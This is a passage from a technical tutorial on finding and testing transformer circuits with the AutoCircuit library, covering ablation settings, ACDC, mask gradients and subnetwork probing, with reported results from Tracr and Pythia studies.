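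However, they ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model running, which tests whether the circuit is necessary. Faithfulness concerns whether it is sufficient. Their circuits contained roughly a tenth of the model's components or fewer, so most activations stayed normal. Testing the faithfulness of a circuit that size would mean replacing most of the model, and Senthil Kumar saw scores collapse under those conditions. Similarly, ablating the sports circuit destroyed performance with either ablation value, but ablating its complement gave very different results for the two values. Ablation methods that agree in a necessity test may therefore disagree in a faithfulness test.

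### What to fix in advance and what to report

A user should choose the method before looking at any scores, because otherwise it is easy to pick the ablation that makes the circuit look most faithful. Some of the settings depend on the circuit. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit made of edges by ablating edges, and distinguishing token positions if the circuit specifies them. In AutoCircuit, that means setting `factorized=True` and, if the circuit specifies positions, using a graph with separate edges for each position.

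The user should write down what the circuit must compute and what can be assumed, then choose the ablation value on that basis. For mean ablation, the user also needs to choose which prompts to average and add more until the score stops changing. The user also needs to specify the metric, its 0% baseline and the order of averaging.

The report should state all of these settings, including the direction and whether the circuit or its complement was ablated. It should give scores for the circuit, the full model and the fully ablated model, along with the spread over individual prompts and the worst cases. If there is more than one sentence pattern, each needs its own score.

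Repeating the test with a second ablation value and reporting both results is also worthwhile, even if the first test answers the intended question. For a circuit found by automatic search, Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on bootstrapped datasets and reporting how much the circuits overlap and how much their error varies.

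## Finding a circuit automatically

Each of AutoCircuit's search functions returns a score for every edge, and you can pass these scores directly to `run_circuits`. To get the scores, ACDC patches edges one at a time, mask gradients estimate the effect of every edge at once, and subnetwork probing trains the masks until a small set of edges reproduces the model's output.

### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC in 2023. As AutoCircuit implements it, the search starts from the unpatched model on clean prompts and works back from the output. At each edge it patches in the value from the corrupt prompts and measures the KL divergence from the full model's output. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold, the edge stays patched and drops out of the circuit. Otherwise ACDC restores the edge and keeps it. With a threshold of 0.01, four steps could look like this:

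| Edge | KL before | KL with edge patched | Rise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.004 | Stays patched |
| B | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.008 | Stays patched |
| C | 0.012 | 0.062 | 0.050 | Restored, in the circuit |
| D | 0.012 | 0.011 | −0.001 | Stays patched |

The threshold limits each rise in divergence but not the total. The divergence is already above 0.01 after edge B, and small rises can add up over thousands of edges, so the user still has to measure the finished circuit's faithfulness. The resulting circuit also depends on the order in which ACDC tests the edges. If two edges carry the same information and the model needs only one of them, ACDC removes the one it tests first and keeps the other.

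A single threshold only sorts edges into "in" and "out". To rank them, the library repeats the search at 20 default thresholds between 0.00001 and 0.09, and scores each edge by the lowest threshold at which ACDC removed it. Edges that ACDC never removes score infinity. The ranking can differ slightly from the individual searches, because ACDC sometimes removes an edge at a low threshold and keeps it at a higher one. A user who wants the exact circuit for one threshold should run only that threshold:

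```python
scores = acdc_prune_scores(
    model, train_loader, official_edges=None,
    tao_bases=[3], tao_exps=[-2])   # one threshold: 0.03
```

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit, which is easy to get backwards. In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) ran AutoCircuit's ACDC at a threshold of 0.03 on the indirect-object task to compare small models trained in different ways. They state in the main text that a lower threshold produces a sparser circuit, but correctly state in the appendix that it produces more edges. Comparing circuit sizes at one threshold also requires each circuit's final KL divergence, because circuits found at the same threshold may not be equally faithful.

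The function uses only the first batch of the data loader, so the batch size sets the number of prompts. It always uses resample ablation. On GPT-2 small with separate query, key and value inputs, the default settings require 20 × 32,491 = 649,820 runs, although many start partway through the model.

### Mask gradients

A gradient shows how fast an output changes as an input starts to change. AutoCircuit's *Mask gradient* function calculates the gradient of the model's answer with respect to every mask. Because a mask *m* adds *m* × (*r* − *o*) to the destination's input, the score of an edge is

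score = (*r* − *o*) · (gradient of the answer with respect to the destination's input)

where *o* is the source's current output and *r* its replacement. One backward pass, the procedure that normally computes gradients for training, gives the scores of all edges together.

In the toy model with the squaring MLP, the attention head outputs 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupt prompt, so *r* − *o* = −2 for the edge from attention to the MLP. The MLP's input is 5, where the slope of the square is 10, so the edge's score is −2 × 10 = −20. Patching the edge changes the model's output by only −16, from 30 to 14. The estimate is too large because the slope decreases as the MLP's input falls from 5 to 3.

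Averaging the gradient over several mask values corrects for this:

| Mask on the edge | MLP reads | Slope | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | −20 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | −16 |
| 1 | 3 | 6 | −12 |

The average is −16, which is exactly right here because the gradient changes at a constant rate. For most functions, the average would be closer but not exact. This technique is called integrated gradients, and setting `integrated_grad_samples=2` selects these three mask values.

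However, the library changes the masks of all edges together. When the edge from the MLP to the output is also half patched, the gradient for the attention edge is −8 instead of −16. When it is fully patched, the gradient is 0 because the output no longer depends on the MLP's input. The average is then about −9. An integrated score in AutoCircuit therefore measures an edge's contribution as the whole model moves from clean to ablated, not the effect of patching that edge alone.

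With all masks at 0 and the gradient taken on logits, the function is exactly equivalent to edge attribution patching:

```python
scores = mask_gradient_prune_scores(
    model, train_loader, mask_val=0.0,
    answer_function="avg_diff", grad_function="logit",
    official_edges=None)
```

`avg_diff` is the difference between the right and wrong answers' logits. KL divergence would not work as the target here because every edge would score 0. It compares the patched model with the unpatched one, so it is 0 when all masks are 0. It can never be negative, so this is a minimum, where the slope is zero in every direction. ACDC can use KL divergence because it patches each edge fully and measures the result.

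Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced edge attribution patching in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* and compared its estimates with real patching on the docstring task. The match was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice the true effect. Ranking edges by these estimates was still better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had traced by hand on two of three tasks, while ACDC with KL divergence did better on the third. Running ACDC on only the edges that attribution patching had kept improved the docstring result further, so they recommend using the two methods in that order. AutoCircuit's ACDC function tests every edge in the model, and a user would have to edit the code to restrict it.

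### Subnetwork probing

Instead of scoring edges in the intact model, AutoCircuit's *Subnetwork probing* function trains all the masks together by gradient descent, while the model's own weights stay fixed. By default it minimises

loss = KL divergence from the full model + 10 × (edges in the circuit / all edges)

With a penalty weight of 10, dropping 1% of the edges lowers the penalty by 0.1, so it reduces the total loss only if the KL divergence rises by less than 0.1. Users can change the weight with `regularize_lambda`. They can also set a target number of edges with `circuit_size`, and the penalty then applies only to edges beyond that number.

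Training runs for 20 passes through the data by default. It uses a "hard concrete" mask function, which adds random noise and pushes most masks to exactly 0 or 1. Without it, training could settle on many half-patched edges, which do not correspond to any circuit. The documentation says this function is often critical for good results.

By default, the function runs the model on corrupt prompts and patches clean values into as few edges as possible. With `tree_optimisation=True`, it instead runs the model on clean prompts and trains to ablate as many edges as possible. This matches the stricter faithfulness test, which ablates every edge outside the circuit. The documentation describes the replacement as resampling, but the lines of code that would select resampling are commented out, so users should check which ablation their installed copy applies.

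AutoCircuit's *Circuit probing* function repeats the training for each circuit size in a list, then ranks each edge by the size of the smallest trained circuit that contains it.

### A test where the algorithm is known

Judging these searches requires a model whose correct circuit is known. Miller and colleagues used Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One of their two models, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the share of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4. The program uses only one MLP and one attention head between the input and the output.

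Conmy and colleagues included the edge from the input to the attention head in the reference circuit. The model uses this edge only to get each character's position. The edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation, which erases the position. Resample ablation replaces the position with an identical one from another prompt, so the model works without the edge.

The original test took circuits found by searches that used or approximated resampling and compared them with a reference circuit for zero ablation. The searches appeared to miss part of the reference circuit, but that part was unnecessary under resampling. When Miller and colleagues used the reference circuit for resampling, ACDC, subnetwork probing and an older gradient method called head importance scoring all recovered it perfectly on both models.

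ACDC already worked on edges, but subnetwork probing and head importance scoring originally scored nodes and had to be adapted. The earlier test had kept every edge between two important nodes. This can include an edge that does nothing, because two components may both matter without one depending on the other's output.

The result supports the claim that the ablation partly defines the task, since the same program has two correct circuits. It also shows that a search can look worse than it is when its reference circuit comes from a different ablation. It is weaker evidence about how well the searches perform on language models, which have far more edges and often several routes to the same answer.

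### Seventy-five circuits in Pythia

Redundant routes mattered in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a June 2026 study by Alireza Bayat Makou and colleagues. They used AutoCircuit to test whether a model copies rare and common words with different circuits. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. The corrupt prompt replaces the repeated five words with random ones.

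The researchers chose AutoCircuit because the original ACDC code failed on Pythia models in early tests. In a Pythia layer, the attention heads and the MLP read the same input and run in parallel, so no edge can connect them. AutoCircuit accounts for this, and its faster patching made it practical to try many thresholds.

They searched five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model they used four bands of word frequency and a control mixture, and drew three separate samples of prompts for each, giving 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits. To set the threshold, they tried 11 values on the control mixture and discarded any value if another gave both a smaller circuit and a lower KL divergence. From the rest they chose one threshold for each model, looking for at least 80% of the model's accuracy, a KL divergence below 0.5 and a reasonable size. For Pythia 410M they chose about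 0.00025, which kept 3,444 of 80,581 edges and 96.8% of the accuracy. The neighbouring thresholds kept 5,949 and 2,073 edges.

The paper's formula for ACDC requires the total KL divergence to stay below the threshold, but these circuits ended with divergences of 0.24 to 0.50 at thresholds below 0.002. That is possible only under the rule in AutoCircuit's code, where the threshold limits each increase in divergence.

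The work took about 736 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, including 289 to choose thresholds. A single search took between 80 seconds and 3.5 hours. The researchers supplied 256 prompts per search, but ACDC uses only one batch. Larger models needed smaller batches, so the search on Pythia 1.4B used only 64 prompts.

In Pythia 1.4B, two circuits for different frequency bands shared on average 37% of the edges that appeared in either. Two circuits for the same band shared only 39%, so most of the difference came from the search and the sample of prompts.

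The circuits also largely worked in place of one another. Edges that ACDC found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on that band. In the four larger models, edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. Transfer was uneven in Pythia 1.4B, where circuits for rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits for common words reached 71.7% on rarer ones. The rare-word circuits were larger, which may explain the gap.

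The researchers checked that their method could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow two separate rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer. In these models, the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The Pythia result is therefore unlikely to come from a test that makes all circuits look alike.

A looser test would have made most of these comparisons misleading. For the core circuit, made up of the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy rose by 22 percentage points in Pythia 70M and 85 points in Pythia 1.4B when the researchers kept all outgoing edges of its nodes instead of only the edges ACDC had selected. The looser test restored the circuit's missing connections, so an incomplete circuit looked almost complete. The original test of the indirect-object circuit had the same problem.

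### Why gradient methods get mixed results

The Pythia study also tried edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges as ACDC's kept only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's kept 79–99%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to reach half of the full model's accuracy. Yet *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also notes that a version of EAP-IG had the best average performance on MIB, a 2025 benchmark of interpretability methods that covers synthetic and pretrained models.

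The comparisons differ in at least three ways. The Pythia study used one copying task, while the MIB result is an average. It also compared the methods at circuit sizes chosen because ACDC did well there, which favours ACDC. Finally, the best method on MIB was EAP-IG-inputs, which averages gradients while moving the model's input from one prompt to the other. The Pythia study describes plain attribution patching as a gradient at mask value zero, so it probably used AutoCircuit's version, which moves the masks instead of the input. The study did not test which of these differences matters most.

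The researchers attribute this to gradient methods scoring edges independently. The highest-scoring edges may not form a path from input to output, and an edge is useless if the circuit lacks the edges that feed it. ACDC tests each edge with its earlier removals in place, so it keeps an edge that has become necessary. A ranking can place most of the right edges near the top and still omit one the circuit needs. This would also explain why attribution patching did well in the test by Syed and colleagues, which measured overlap with known circuits.

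### Choosing a search

The costs differ by orders of magnitude. For GPT-2 small with ten batches of prompts, and leaving out the few runs that store activations, the searches need:

| Search | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Mask gradients at 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Mask gradients with `integrated_grad_samples=10` | 110 | 110 |
| Subnetwork probing, default length | 200 | 200 |
| ACDC, one threshold | 32,491, on one batch | 0 |
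| ACDC, default thresholds | 649,820, on one batch | 0 |

Mask gradients are a good starting point for a large model or a first look at a task. They also support zero and mean ablation through the `ablation_type` argument, which matters if the later faithfulness test will use either one. The scores are good for ranking edges but not for measuring how much an edge matters, so any edge cited in a conclusion is worth patching directly. If the top-ranked edges perform badly as a circuit, adding more edges is a quick next step.

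ACDC suits a small or medium-sized model when you want a compact circuit that works under resample ablation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running at least three searches on different samples of prompts and keeping the edges that appear in most of the resulting circuits. If compute is limited, three searches at one well-chosen threshold are more informative than one search at all 20 thresholds.

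Subnetwork probing is better when the user needs a circuit of a set size or wants to discourage certain edges, which the `avoid_edges` argument allows. It needs far less compute than ACDC on a large graph and still evaluates edges in combination, but its backward passes need more memory, and the result depends on the penalty and the learning rate. Training can also fit the masks to particular prompts, so the function accepts a separate validation set, and the final faithfulness test should use prompts that were not used in the search.
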